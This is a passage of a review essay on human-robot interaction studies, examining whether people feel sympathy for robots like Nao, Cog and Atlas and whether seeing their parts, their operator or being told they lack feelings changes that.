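People waited longest before switching off the robot that had been businesslike until it suddenly begged. If hesitation measured sympathy, they should have waited longest for the robot that had joked with them. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed, so the delay may reflect surprise. A few very slow people may also have raised the group's 14.4-second average, because its times varied greatly.

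Surprise doesn't fully explain the delay. The plea delayed people with relatively favourable attitudes to robots but made no significant difference to those with very negative ones, who presumably didn't expect it either. Sympathy fits this pattern better, although people who like robots may also have been more curious about what Nao would do next.

Obedience could have affected the choice in either direction. Participants rated whether the announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice on a scale from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice). Their answers averaged 2.9 and varied widely, so some of those who switched Nao off may have felt sorry for it but thought the experimenter wanted it off. Schömbs and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study where experimenters asked children to put a robot away in a box in the middle of a game. Several children explained that adults were allowed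 to do that. Some also said the robot was tired and the box was its home, so they talked about it as a living thing while agreeing to put it away.

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested obedience more directly by repeating one of Stanley Milgram's experiments with a robot. Milgram had an experimenter urge participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the version that Bartneck and colleagues used for comparison, 40% of participants went up to the maximum with a human learner. All of the participants did so with the robot, although Horstmann and colleagues report that they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for it. They may still have believed that the robot felt pain, since Milgram's participants also obeyed while thinking that they were hurting a person.

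### A robot afraid of losing its memory

In *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023), Gena, Manini and colleagues asked people in Turin both what they felt and what they thought the robot Nao could feel. Thirty-two master's students in computing and AI each solved a crossword with Nao's help. For sixteen of them, Nao broke down after five minutes. It thrashed its arms and legs, crawled, imitated a gorilla and said it had a virus. It then begged the student not to tell the programmer, who would erase its memories to fix it.

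Afterwards, 12 of these 16 students said Nao had seemed capable of feeling emotions, compared with 6 of the 16 whose robot had no scripted breakdown. Gena and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives about 0.07. On a separate questionnaire, the students who saw the breakdown also rated Nao's emotional capacities higher (5.75 out of 10, against 2.87). The difference was limited to certain kinds of feeling. Of the students who saw the breakdown, 12 said Nao could be scared at least a little, but 10 said it could not feel hot or cold at all, the same number as in the other group.

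The students' own emotions are less clear. Gena and colleagues counted eleven students' answers as emotional reactions to the breakdown, most often fear or sadness. They interpret the fear as empathy because they think the students were sharing what Nao expressed. But one student they quote was afraid that Nao might be damaged, and another didn't know how it might react and hoped it wouldn't fall. People have similar worries about a laptop at the edge of a table, so these answers may not show empathy.

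Gena and colleagues suggest that empathy and the attribution of feelings go together. But the students may have attributed fear to Nao because it said it was afraid, whether or not they felt any empathy. A later experiment from the same university supports this explanation. In *Investigating the relationship between empathy and attribution of mental states to robots*, Lillo, Saracco and colleagues (2024) had 34 adults chat with a virtual Nao that was either expressive or apathetic. Nothing bad happened to it, but the expressive version still scored 7.5 out of 10 for emotional capacities, compared with 1.9 for the apathetic one. Among 34 children and teenagers, both versions scored about 7.5. Adults evidently take a robot's expressions as a sign of feeling even when there is nothing to pity. To isolate the effect of pity, researchers would need a Nao that breaks down without saying it is afraid.

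The Turin experiment was based on one by Seo and colleagues (2015). In that earlier experiment, the programmer did come in and reset the robot, and Nao then introduced itself to the participant again. People felt more sympathy for a physical Nao than for a simulated one. Being in the same room as a robot may strengthen sympathy, even if it weakens the effect of what people have read about the robot beforehand.

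### When harm or help changes the mind people see

People may pity a robot because they see feelings in it, but the harm itself may also lead them to see more of a mind. Adrian Ward and colleagues (2013) had people read stories in which someone intentionally harmed a victim whose mind was in doubt, such as a patient in a vegetative state or a sophisticated social robot. Readers attributed more mind to the victim, particularly more capacity for pain, than when nobody harmed it.

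Ward and colleagues explain this as "dyadic completion". People expect a moral act to involve two parties, one who acts and one who feels the effects. When they read about cruelty to something apparently mindless, the second party is missing, so they suppose that the thing can feel. A simpler possibility is that readers take a story about someone abusing a robot as a hint that its author thinks the robot has a mind. But readers attributed less mind to a normal, conscious human who was harmed than to one who wasn't. Ward and colleagues suggest that people may dehumanise victims who clearly have minds, and that this can't happen to a robot because it has so little perceived mind to lose.

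If thinking of a moral act leads people to see a mind in whoever receives it, helping a robot should have this effect as well as harming it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this with 129 people in Japan, who read about a relative's housework robot that had broken down. Depending on the version, either the reader or the relative, with the reader watching, repaired the robot or just moved it to the next room. People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it. When the relative did the work, it made no difference whether the robot was repaired or moved.

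The fact that a repaired robot works while a moved one is still broken may have affected the ratings, but it can't fully explain them, because it was equally true when the relative did the repair. Perhaps people who put effort into something like to think that it appreciates the result. The effect was clear only for pleasure, the capacity the researchers had chosen in advance, and was weaker for experience as a whole (p = 0.087 among those who imagined acting). People who imagined repairing the robot were also more reluctant to throw it away, but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat.

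Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures instead of stories. Each of 253 people saw a computer-generated human or robot face, with or without a burn on one side, and a hand pointing a taser at it or offering it a flower. They rated the figure's capacity for experience from 1 to 7. Overall, figures with a burn scored higher. Scores did not differ significantly between the taser and the flower. This result is consistent with dyadic completion, since both are moral acts, but the study had no picture without a hand for comparison.

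Ratings of the robot give little support to Küster and Swiderska's claim that harm increased perceived mind for both the human and the robot. With the taser, the robot's average was 2.00 without the burn and 2.28 with it. With the flower, it was 2.26 without the burn and 2.42 with it. The average rise was about 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.25 to 0.7 if the groups were of equal size. Most of the overall effect came from the human with the flower, whose average rose from 4.05 to 5.37. The burn may well have had a small effect on how people rated the robot, but the experiment can't confirm it.

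Cutting a robot open to show its machinery, as XPeng did with IRON, can also look like injuring it. If visible injury makes people see more capacity for pain in the robot, it would partly cancel out any effect of seeing the wiring. A researcher who measured only the total effect could then wrongly conclude that the wiring had none.

### Feeling sorry for a robot without believing that it feels

The best evidence on whether empathy depends on belief comes from experiments that vary how a robot is treated separately from what people are told about its mind. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) reports two such experiments, using videos of Atlas, a faceless humanoid from Boston Dynamics. In one video, a man with a hockey stick keeps pushing a box out of the robot's reach and then knocks the robot over. In another,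 the robot works undisturbed. The researchers described Atlas either as a simple tool or as a machine that could think and feel. In the first experiment, 559 participants read the description before the video. In the second, 396 heard it from a narrator during a longer video. Participants then rated how "empathic", "softhearted" and "compassionate" they felt, from 1 to 5.

| Description of Atlas | Undisturbed | Mistreated |
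|---|---|---|
| Simple tool, first experiment | 2.39 | 3.34 |
| Able to feel, first experiment | 2.31 | 3.54 |
| Simple tool, second experiment | 1.91 | 2.25 |
| Able to feel, second experiment | 2.57 | 2.83 |

Mistreatment raised empathy in both experiments, by about one point in the first and 0.3 in the second. This happened even when Atlas was described as just a tool, and Grundke and colleagues found no significant evidence that the description changed the size of the effect. The description itself made no significant difference to empathy in the first experiment, but it did in the second, where people felt more empathy for the robot described as having feelings, whether or not anyone attacked it. They also liked that robot slightly more, contrary to the idea that a machine with feelings is unsettling.

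People don't seem to have to believe that a robot can feel to be moved when somebody knocks it over. That belief may increase their empathy in general. However, Grundke and colleagues didn't ask these participants what they believed. They did test the second set of videos on 423 other people, who rated the robot's mind at an average of 4.31 out of 7 when it was described as able to feel and 2.03 when it was described as a tool. The description therefore worked on average, but some people who heard that Atlas was a tool may have ignored this when it fell, and they may be the ones who felt sorry for it.

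To rule that out, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions and report how many felt sorry for the robot while denying that it could feel. None of these experiments gives that number, and averages are a poor substitute. In the study with the burned faces, for example, people rated their empathy for the injured robot at about 3.2 out of 7 on average, and its capacity for pain at about 2.6. These are different scales, so the gap between the scores means little, and both averages are below the midpoint. People who saw more capacity for pain in the robot tended to attribute more mind to it, as did people who felt more empathy. So one response can occur without the other, as the Atlas results suggest, but they often occur together.

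Social desirability is another reason for caution, since few people want to appear callous after watching someone bully a victim, and "softhearted" and "compassionate" are flattering words to choose. Horstmann and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling participants that the experimenter could neither see nor hear them while they were with Nao, though there were cameras in the room. Bodily and brain measures are less prone to this bias, but they can't show what a person believes.

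Scenes of dramatic cruelty may also exaggerate how strongly people respond to robots in ordinary life. Schömbs and colleagues call such scenes unrealistic and tried a cooperative task instead. In their online experiment, 180 people read a friendly or technical description of either the humanoid Pepper or an industrial arm, then followed the robot's instructions. Afterwards they could sign a petition for the robot, write in its guestbook or leave. Neither a human-like appearance nor a friendly description had a significant effect on empathy or on what people did, although the study was not designed to detect small effects. A follow-up analysis suggested that a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise might matter more.

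Everyone in these experiments knew the figure was a robot, so the results bear only on the weak Garland test, and only where people attributed some form of consciousness to the robot and didn't just feel sorry for it. Even the computing students in Turin hadn't heard that Nao's fear was scripted. A study by Kwak and colleagues suggests that knowing more about what causes a robot's distress could make a difference. Children had to give a simple robot called Mung electric shocks when it made mistakes, and bruises appeared on its body. They felt more empathy when the robot was conveying the emotions of a remote person than when it supposedly had emotions of its own. Gena and colleagues take this to mean that a robot with more agency gets less empathy. A simpler explanation is that the children felt sorrier when they thought a real person was being hurt.

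## What happens when people see the parts or the operator

In the summer of 2001, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let sixty children play with the humanoid robots Kismet and Cog, and then showed thirty of them how Cog worked. Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues report in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* that the explanation made little difference and the children went on treating Cog as a creature with feelings. This is the only study found so far in which researchers let people warm to a robot and then methodically showed them how it worked. It had no control group, so it can't show how much the explanation changed the children's views.

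### Kismet, Cog and sixty children

Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer, ran the study with Cynthia Breazeal, who had led the development of the robot Kismet, and Brian Scassellati, who had done the same for Cog. Olivia Dasté, Turkle's research assistant, joined when the analysis began.

Respondents to the 2007 survey of mind perception knew Kismet only from a picture and a few lines of text. The robot is a head on a platform, with doll's eyes, false lashes, ears of folded paper and lips made from red rubber tubing. It babbles, seems to look people in the eye and can sometimes repeat a word. Cog is an upper body with a visible frame of steel rods. It turns towards people and copies their arm movements, but it doesn't talk or respond to speech, and one of its arms didn't work throughout the study.

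Much of the machinery was in view from the start. Both robots were plugged in, and Turkle and colleagues write that this seemed irrelevant to the children. Eugene, aged eight, saw Kismet's cables but thought they were its hair.

Families volunteered after reading an invitation to a study of what children think about robots, so the group probably included more robot enthusiasts than a typical school class. The stated age range is 8 to 13, but several of the children described in the paper were five, six or seven. Each child first met the robot in a group and then had about twenty minutes of individual time with it, with at least one researcher and one roboticist present. A researcher then interviewed the child. Standard questions included whether the robot was alive, whether it could be a friend and whether the child would like to have it at home. After the interview, the children returned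 for about half an hour with the robot and the roboticist.

The children who met Cog were given the explanation during this last session. Scassellati showed them the computers that helped run the robot and the monitors that displayed what its cameras picked up. He demonstrated in real time how it processed information, and answered their questions. Each child then took a turn "driving" Cog, which meant switching off its autonomous behaviour and controlling its movements from a computer.

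Scassellati thought it would be wrong for children to go home believing that Cog was an animate creature. The team wrongly predicted that the demonstration would change how sentient the robot seemed.

### What the children said afterwards

Turkle and colleagues write that making Cog transparent had "very little visible effect". The children found the explanation interesting, and some found it compelling, but they still felt they had a relationship with the robot. Turkle and colleagues compare this to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions. She might accept the explanation without thinking it mattered to the friendship.

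Their main example is Blair, aged nine. After her first session she said that Cog certainly had feelings. She thought it might have been shy and said it was happy to meet so many new children. Scassellati then turned on the screen connected to Cog's cameras and had her guess what the robot would look at next. She was excited to work out that it was looking at her because of her brightly coloured shirt. She then controlled its movements from a computer.

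Afterwards Blair said she had learned that Cog "likes to move its arm". She thought it had probably hurt when Cog noticed that its other arm was broken. The researcher asked whether she meant pain or feeling bad, and she said it had hurt Cog's feelings. When asked, she said Cog was alive. Before the demonstration she had said it was alive because it moved on its own, so the researcher asked what made it alive now that she had been the one moving it. Blair answered that it felt more alive this time, maybe because she got to move it, and that it "just felt more real".

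Turkle and colleagues conclude that controlling Cog strengthened Blair's sense that it was alive. But Blair, who was nine and had just made the robot's arm go up, may instead have called it "more real" because it was more exciting. She was also asked what made Cog alive "this time", which assumed that it was alive. Her remark about the broken arm is better evidence, because she raised the subject herself and it concerns a feeling. Something can be alive without feeling anything, as most people would say of a plant. Most of the children placed the robots in an in-between category, "sort of alive".

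Blair's two answers are also more consistent than they look. Cog had been moving by itself in the first session, so the demonstration did not reveal a hidden operator, although Turkle and colleagues compare it to the scene in *The Wizard of Oz* that reveals the man behind the curtain. Blair learned from driving the robot that somebody could control it, but she could still think that when nobody was controlling it, Cog moved because it wanted to.

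Other children used what they learned about the machinery to get on better with the robot. Researchers showed Jonathan, aged eight, a display of the words that Kismet's speech recognition was picking up. He read the words back to Kismet, trying to speak its language. When that failed, he said that it wasn't hearing him very well, and he later decided that it had stopped talking because it preferred his brothers. Fara, aged eleven, noticed a delay in Cog's responses and explained with sympathy that things took a while to run through its brain.

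Kismet had broken down before Eugene's session, so the roboticist told him how it worked before he met it. He seemed surprised to learn that its parts were made and not grown. When he then met Kismet, he said that it was only sleeping with its eyes open, as his father did. He later tried repeatedly to make it say "I love you", and was intensely relieved when he thought it had. For Eugene at least, knowing beforehand how Kismet worked did not prevent him from attributing feelings to it.

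### The children who saw a machine

In an endnote, Turkle and colleagues mention a few children who had treated Kismet or Cog from the start as an object to be understood. Scassellati's demonstration reinforced this attitude. The endnote doesn't give the children's number or ages.

These exceptions change the meaning of the main result. If the explanation made Cog more of a machine to some children and more alive to others, such as Blair, then it had an effect that depended on how the child already saw the robot. The average across all thirty children might still have barely changed. Turkle and colleagues also limited their claim, writing that the sense of relationship stayed intact *if* a child felt connected to the robot as a sentient other. This makes the claim harder to test, since a child who lost interest after the demonstration could be counted as never having felt the connection.

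Two older boys doubted that Cog felt much. Steven, thirteen, thought that it had reached out to say hello, but that it couldn't feel pain because it had no heart. He added that it might feel bad, though not strongly, if a girlfriend broke up with it. His friend Philip, twelve, agreed that Cog could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak". The paper doesn't connect their doubts to the demonstration. A single question about whether Cog has feelings would have missed that Steven granted it an intention and a mild emotion while denying it pain.

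### How much weight the Cog study can bear

Turkle and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and qualitative, not as an experiment. They don't report how many children called Cog alive or said it had feelings before and after the explanation, so readers can't tell whether Blair was typical or just the most striking of the thirty.

The missing control group matters because the demonstration also gave the children more time with Cog. If another half-hour with a robot usually makes children fonder of it, and learning how it works makes them less inclined to think it feels, the two effects could cancel out and an observer would see no change.

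Breazeal and Scassellati, who made the robots, are also co-authors. They helped collect the data and discussed the findings, while Turkle and Dasté were responsible for the analysis. Scassellati said he was interested in dispelling the illusion, so he had no obvious reason to want the demonstration to fail. Bias is a greater risk in the interpretation, because Turkle had been studying children's relationships with electronic toys since the late 1970s and had already argued that people take such objects "at interface value". The paper doesn't mention independent readers checking how she and Dasté interpreted the recordings.

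The adults' behaviour may also have encouraged the children to treat the robots socially. If a child seemed unsure what to do, the researchers might suggest getting Cog to wave. Scassellati, who built the robot, asked Jazmyn, aged nine, whether she had tried shaking its hand, and later whether a new version should dance for her or with her. These are natural questions to ask a child, but they imply that the robot is a partner.

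Fieldwork with much younger children suggests that such behaviour can matter a great deal. In *When a robot is social*, Alač, Movellan and Tanaka (2011) analysed two episodes from more than two years of a robotics team's visits to a university preschool. The robot, RUBI, had a screen, cameras for eyes and a sensor in its right hand for recognising toys. None of this was hidden from the two-year-olds, and the robot's designers were in the room with them.

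In one episode, RUBI's batteries were too weak to run its computers. The lead researcher and the teacher sat on the floor, with two toddlers standing next to them, and practised a game for a later visit. All four faced away from the robot. Then a third toddler silently began to involve RUBI, and eventually the whole group was attending to the robot even though it was switched off. In the other episode, a researcher pretended to ignore the robot, and the toddlers lost interest in it too. Alač and colleagues conclude that a robot's social character depends partly on how the people around it look, gesture and speak.

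Two selected episodes can't show how often this happens, and toddlers who ignore a robot may be following an adult's gaze. But if the effect extends to older children, the adults may partly explain what persisted after Cog's demonstration. A demonstrator who explains the motors in a flat voice and calls the robot "it" might get a different result from one who asks whether the robot should dance.

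### A remote control in plain view

Van Straten, Peter and Kühne ran an experiment that included the comparison group the Cog study lacked, though it tested a different kind of disclosure. In their experiment, 168 children aged 7 to 10 interacted with a robot that a person controlled remotely. The researchers openly showed some of the children the remote control and kept the operator hidden from the others, as in the usual Wizard-of-Oz set-up.

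Children who knew the robot was remotely controlled thought it was less able to act by itself (less autonomous) and anthropomorphised it less. Knowing this did not significantly affect how alive the robot seemed (animacy), how much it felt like being with somebody (social presence), how close the children felt to it, or how much they trusted it.

The drop in perceived autonomy is unsurprising, since the robot wasn't acting by itself, but it does show that the children understood what they had seen. Without it, the unchanged ratings might only mean that nobody had noticed the operator. The drop in anthropomorphism is more informative, because Turkle and colleagues had written that learning how the robots worked affected anthropomorphism little if at all, and here a disclosure reduced it.

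The unchanged results for closeness and trust are good evidence that seeing the operator doesn't destroy either, but weak evidence that it has no effect on them. If half of the children were in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between the groups would extend about 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero in closeness would be compatible with a real loss of about that size. The experiment would have needed about 350 children to have an 80% chance of detecting such a loss.

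Some of the closeness may also have been reasonable. A child who talks to a remotely controlled robot is talking to somebody, so learning about the operator gives her no reason to think she is alone. If she still feels a social presence afterward, she may be sensing a mind in the robot or the person controlling it. To distinguish between these, researchers would have to ask in a questionnaire whom she felt close to.

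It could also matter when children learn about the operator. A child who knows from the beginning never has to revise her view of the robot, unlike one who has already made friends with it. In *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal proposed a study that would tell some children about the operator before the interaction and others afterwards, but the paper has no results. They explain that researchers often rely on hidden operators with children because technologies such as speech recognition work less well for children than for adults.

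There is also an ethical reason to do such a study. In the workshop paper *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015) discuss two incidents from their own field. In one, children told secrets to a robot, and the other involved deceiving children about a robot's agency. When a child tells a secret to a remotely controlled robot, an adult hears it. If being open about the operator does little to reduce closeness or trust, as the experiment with 168 children suggests, researchers have less excuse for hiding the operator.

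### An android with and without its skin

There is less evidence on adults. I found no study in which adults rated a robot's feelings before and after seeing inside it. The study that compared Kaspar's face with its wiring, discussed with the uncanny valley, showed each side to different people.

*EEG theta and Mu oscillations during perception of human and robot actions* comes closest to testing what happens when people see a robot's parts. The researchers filmed Repliee Q2, an android built to resemble a particular woman, making identical movements in two sets of videos. In one set it kept its human appearance. For the other, they removed its surface to reveal the wiring, metal arms and joints, and covered the silicone skin on the face and hands because they couldn't take it off. They also filmed the woman herself performing the same actions.

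These videos avoid a problem in most research on appearance, which compares robots that differ in size, shape and movement. They show the same machine making the same movements, with only its surface changed. In *Observation and imitation of actions performed by humans, androids, and robots*, Hofree, Urgen and colleagues (2015) showed the videos to students in San Diego and measured activity in their arm muscles, which can tense slightly when people watch someone else act. The researchers recruited 43 students but analysed data from 27, because equipment or software failed for ten and six didn't follow the instructions.

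The students watched two-second clips of actions such as drinking from a cup, wiping a table and waving, then imitated the actions in a second block. Muscle activity increased during both watching and imitation, even in the arm that was supposed to stay still. During imitation, their muscles responded more strongly to the woman than to either version of the robot. Hofree and colleagues attribute this to her natural movement, since both versions of Repliee Q2 moved mechanically.

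Stripping the android clearly did not stop people's muscles from responding to it, as expected if movement keeps its influence once the casing is open. But a muscle response is weak evidence that people attribute feelings to the robot, because a person's arm could respond to a waving machine that she is certain feels nothing. The students also rated the robot and the woman before and after the main experiment, but the two ratings that Hofree and colleagues name, human-likeness and comfort, don't show whether anyone thought the robot could feel.

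The experiment also wasn't a full disclosure. Hofree and colleagues told the students that they would see three agents, and whether each was a human or a robot, so a student could easily have taken the android and the stripped robot for two different machines. That student would have seen Repliee Q2's wiring without learning what lay under the android's skin. The stripped version's face was also covered, so it lost its human face and gained visible wires at the same time. If it had seemed less able to feel, either change could have been the cause.

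Removing the surface also makes the robot's looks match its movement. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* suggests that a conflict between the two may cause the uncanny valley, so people might like a fully stripped robot more while attributing less feeling to it. Researchers shouldn't use ratings of liking and attributed feeling interchangeably.

Researchers could easily turn these videos into a proper test. They could show people the android, ask whether it can feel pain, show them a film of its covering coming off, and then show the android with its skin back on and ask again. A control group would watch a film of equal length about something else. Both groups would then judge the same face and movements, but only the first would know from the film what was underneath.

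### People who build robots

Roboticists are the obvious candidates for the strong Garland test, because they know in technical detail why a robot behaves as it does. If they still attributed feelings to it, ignorance of how it works could not be the reason.

A robot's designer can know in detail how it is meant to affect people. Breazeal gave Kismet large eyes and other infant-like features because people tend to respond to such features with care, and she hoped they would treat the robot as a cute creature in need of protection. We found no measurement of whether the features also worked on Breazeal, who knew their purpose, or on her colleagues.

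There is better evidence on how roboticists talk. In *More Than Machines?*, Voss asks why people who know that robots are just machines so often speak of them as if they were alive. She covers robotics research and development, science communication and the media, and counts scientists and engineers among those who have to deal with robots that seem "a little bit alive". Turkle and colleagues also speak of a robot this way when they write that Scassellati's explanation might help to account for Cog "having a bad day". The phrase is a convenient way to describe a machine that isn't working properly, as it would also be for an engineer, and doesn't show that they thought Cog had moods.

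Behaviour gives a slightly stronger hint. Turkle and colleagues recall the graduate students of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. The students knew that the program couldn't understand them, but they still wanted to confide in it and to be alone with it. This troubled Weizenbaum, because he considered the program little more than a parlour trick. Technical knowledge, then, doesn't always remove the wish to talk to a machine. But people can want to confide in something without believing that it understands them, as they do when they write in a diary.

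Most of the computing and AI students in Turin said that a distressed Nao had seemed capable of emotions, which comes closer to answering the question about belief. But studying computing is different from knowing how that particular robot works. To test the effect of knowing the system, a researcher could ask the same questions about one robot to three groups: the engineers who programmed it, engineers from another laboratory and people with no technical training. Even then, people who choose to build social robots may already be unusually fond of them, so a high rating from the builders wouldn't prove that their knowledge hadn't lowered it.

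### Why the parts and the operator may have different effects

People who see a robot's parts learn what it is made of, but they can still explain its behaviour by what it wants or feels, because the behaviour still comes from the robot. If they see an operator, they learn that the behaviour comes from somebody else. For example, when an operator types a sentence for the robot to say about being sad, any sadness is the operator's rather than the robot's.

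This may explain why children who saw the remote control anthropomorphised the robot less, while those who saw Cog's computers apparently showed no such drop. But the two studies also used different robots and methods, and a questionnaire with a comparison group can detect a moderate drop that observers would miss in conversations with thirty children.

Cog's demonstration also mixed the two kinds of disclosure, because the children saw the computers and then took control. Operating a robot may be quite different from discovering that someone else operates it. A child who discovers that a stranger has been speaking through her robot friend loses something, whereas Blair gained a way to play with hers. The Japanese readers who imagined repairing a robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure, and taking part may have had a similar effect on Blair.

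Opening a robot can also make it look injured, which may offset some of the effect of seeing its parts. Showing people a remote control doesn't make the robot look injured. Girls in the MIT study called Cog "wounded" because of its arm, and Blair imagined it asking why someone had taken the arm off. Swiderska and Küster (2018) report in *Avatars in Pain* that visible facial wounds lead people to attribute more mind to robots as well as humans, but their later study with burned faces only weakly supported this for robots.

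The children who gave electric shocks to the robot Mung felt more empathy when it conveyed the emotions of a remote person. Discovering an operator could therefore make people think that the robot feels less but still make them sorrier when somebody hits it, because a real person might be upset. People who discover a circuit board don't have this added reason for sympathy.

An experiment could separate these effects with four groups, who would see the parts, the operator, both or neither. The robot would have to stay switched on with its face intact in all four, and the questions would have to distinguish the robot's feelings from the operator's. The effect of the operator alone would be easier to test. Researchers who use a hidden operator normally tell participants at the end of the session, but I found no study in which they then repeated their questions about the robot's mind. They could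 do so in a few minutes, telling half of the participants about the operator before the second round of questions and the other half straight after it.

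## What happens when people are told the robot has no feelings

The most direct form of disclosure is to tell people that the robot feels nothing, which researchers in Amsterdam did with children in two experiments. In the first, children who heard this from an adult trusted the robot less than other children did, but felt about as close to it. In the second, children who heard it from the robot itself trusted the robot less and also felt less close to it.

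### Fourteen interruptions

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 144 children aged 8 and 9 at six Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about twelve minutes with the robot Nao, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat next to the child and interrupted fourteen times. She used the interruptions to tell 72 of the children what Nao lacked. The other 72, the control group, heard remarks unrelated to robots, with almost exactly the same number of words. Nao said the same things to every child.

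When Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, for example, the experimenter told the first group that robots don't have favourite things, because machines don't like or dislike anything. She told the control group that there are more colours than anyone could think of. When Nao mentioned that people are happy when they win a match, she told the first group that robots are made of plastic and wires and can't be happy or sad, and added, "Nao doesn't feel anything!" She told the control group that Dutch football fans dress in orange.

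She also demonstrated some of Nao's limits, so these children didn't have to take everything on trust. When the conversation turned to fries and pancakes, she had the child answer "pizza" and pointed out that Nao couldn't respond properly, because its computer contained sentences only about the other two. Later she turned Nao around, and it carried on with its back to the child.

According to the lesson's script, robots don't want anything themselves, but in a later line Nao "wanted to point to you". The experimenter also said that the computer inside Nao determined everything it did, but a research assistant was controlling the robot from a distance. Most of the children didn't notice her role.

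A different researcher then questioned each child. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Control group | Told what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive (animacy) | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao can choose, think and have emotions (anthropomorphism) | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is a kind of person, not a machine or a fake (anthropomorphism) | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| Nao is like me (similarity) | 2.74 | 1.89 |
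| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person (social presence) | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in closeness (p = 0.24).

The largest difference, about three standard deviations, was on the scale whose statements most closely matched the lesson. One of its four statements was "Nao can think for itself", and the experimenter had just said that Nao couldn't. Another, that Nao can be happy and angry, was the only item about feelings in the whole set, and the paper doesn't report its result separately. Van Straten and colleagues recognised the overlap and used the second anthropomorphism scale as a check. But that scale covers whether Nao is like a machine and whether it remembers the conversation, and the experimenter had more or less answered those questions too.

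Some evidence suggests that the children weren't just repeating what they had heard. They also placed Nao on a nine-point line between a picture of people (1) and a picture of a laptop (9). The control group averaged 5.0, and the children who had repeatedly heard that Nao was a machine averaged 6.0. If they had just been repeating the experimenter's answer, their average should have been much closer to 9. But Nao has a head and limbs and looks nothing like a laptop, so some of them may have been judging its shape.

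The lesson changed children's opinions about Nao much more than it changed their sense of having been with a person. That sense, called social presence, differed by only about 0.4 standard deviations and stayed above the midpoint of the scale. A child who agreed that Nao couldn't think might still say that talking to it had felt like talking to somebody.

### Why closeness fell in one experiment and not the other

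The closeness scale measured whether children considered Nao a friend and felt comfortable around it. A child can do both while believing Nao feels nothing. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters and imaginary companions. So even if closeness had been the same in both groups, that would not show that the children still saw feelings in Nao.

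In a summary of her doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, van Straten concluded that children may consider robots potential friends even when they know the robots' limitations. If so, children could get the benefits of such a friendship without anyone deceiving them. *Transparent robots* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2023) makes this look less certain. In that experiment, 276 children aged 8 to 10 interacted with a robot that either told them it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities, or didn't. Children who heard this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less.

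The two results may differ mostly because the second experiment had more children. With 72 in each group, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations. If the second experiment divided its children equally, it had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34. In the first experiment, closeness was 0.19 standard deviations lower among children who heard the lesson, with a 95% confidence interval from a slight rise to a fall of about 0.5. The data therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that closeness "remained unaffected".

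Suppose that telling children a robot has no feelings lowers closeness by 0.3 standard deviations, whoever tells them. The first experiment would then have had about a 43% chance of detecting the fall, and the second about a 70% chance. The most likely outcome, with a probability of about 40%, would be that the first missed it and the second found it, which is what happened. The 0.3 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that the two results don't need separate explanations.

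The change of speaker could still matter. Van Straten and colleagues chose an adult for the first experiment because they thought children would find her more credible. They also worried that a robot explaining its own limits would seem self-aware, which would undermine the message that it isn't. By that reasoning, the robot's own statement should have had less effect, but closeness fell only in the second experiment, when the robot spoke. Perhaps children who like a robot find it easier to disregard an adult who keeps interrupting it than to disregard the robot itself.

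Having the robot say what it lacks also changes its behaviour. Nao was equally pleasant to be with for both groups in the first experiment. In the second, some children met a robot that talked about its shortcomings, which may have made it less fun to be with, whatever they concluded about its feelings. Small changes in what a robot says can affect how close children feel to it within a single meeting. In *Can You Help Me* (2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 interacted with a robot that had a problem. When the robot responded emotionally, they felt closer to it if it asked for their help than if it didn't.

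A robot describing itself doesn't always reduce closeness, however. *The wizard and I* (2022), the experiment in which some children saw the remote control, also varied whether Nao described itself. Children thought the self-describing robot was less similar to them, but they didn't feel less close to it or trust it less. As with the remote control, the experiment could have missed a moderate fall in closeness or trust. Self-description is also different from denying feelings, since the researchers introduced it as something that might make a robot seem *more* social.

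The two messages differed less than their descriptions suggest. In the second experiment, children heard that the robot was a machine and that it lacked certain capacities, but the experimenter in the first had also said several times that robots are machines.

### What explains the loss of trust

Van Straten and colleagues offered two explanations for the lower trust in their first experiment. The children may have believed less in Nao's honesty and goodwill in general, or they may have thought Nao had been hiding something, since it had never mentioned the limits that the experimenter kept pointing out. The second explanation can't fully account for the drop, because trust also fell when the robot itself volunteered the information. Even with the drop, trust in the first experiment remained fairly high, at 3.89 out of 5.

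*Transparent robots* reports that anthropomorphism mediated the effects on both closeness and trust. Children who heard the facts about the robot saw it as less human-like, and those who did felt less close to it and trusted it less. How similar the children thought the robot was to themselves also mediated the effect on closeness, but not on trust. As in the study of Kaspar's face, the influence could also run the other way, and liking the robot less may have led children to rate it as less human-like.

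The first experiment does not fit this account well. Anthropomorphism fell by almost two points on one scale and by more than one on the other, but closeness fell by only 0.14. If children feel close to a robot because they see it as human-like, closeness should have fallen more. The children's answers may have exaggerated how much their impression of Nao had changed, because an adult had just told them the correct answers.

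### Calling it a robot instead of a friend

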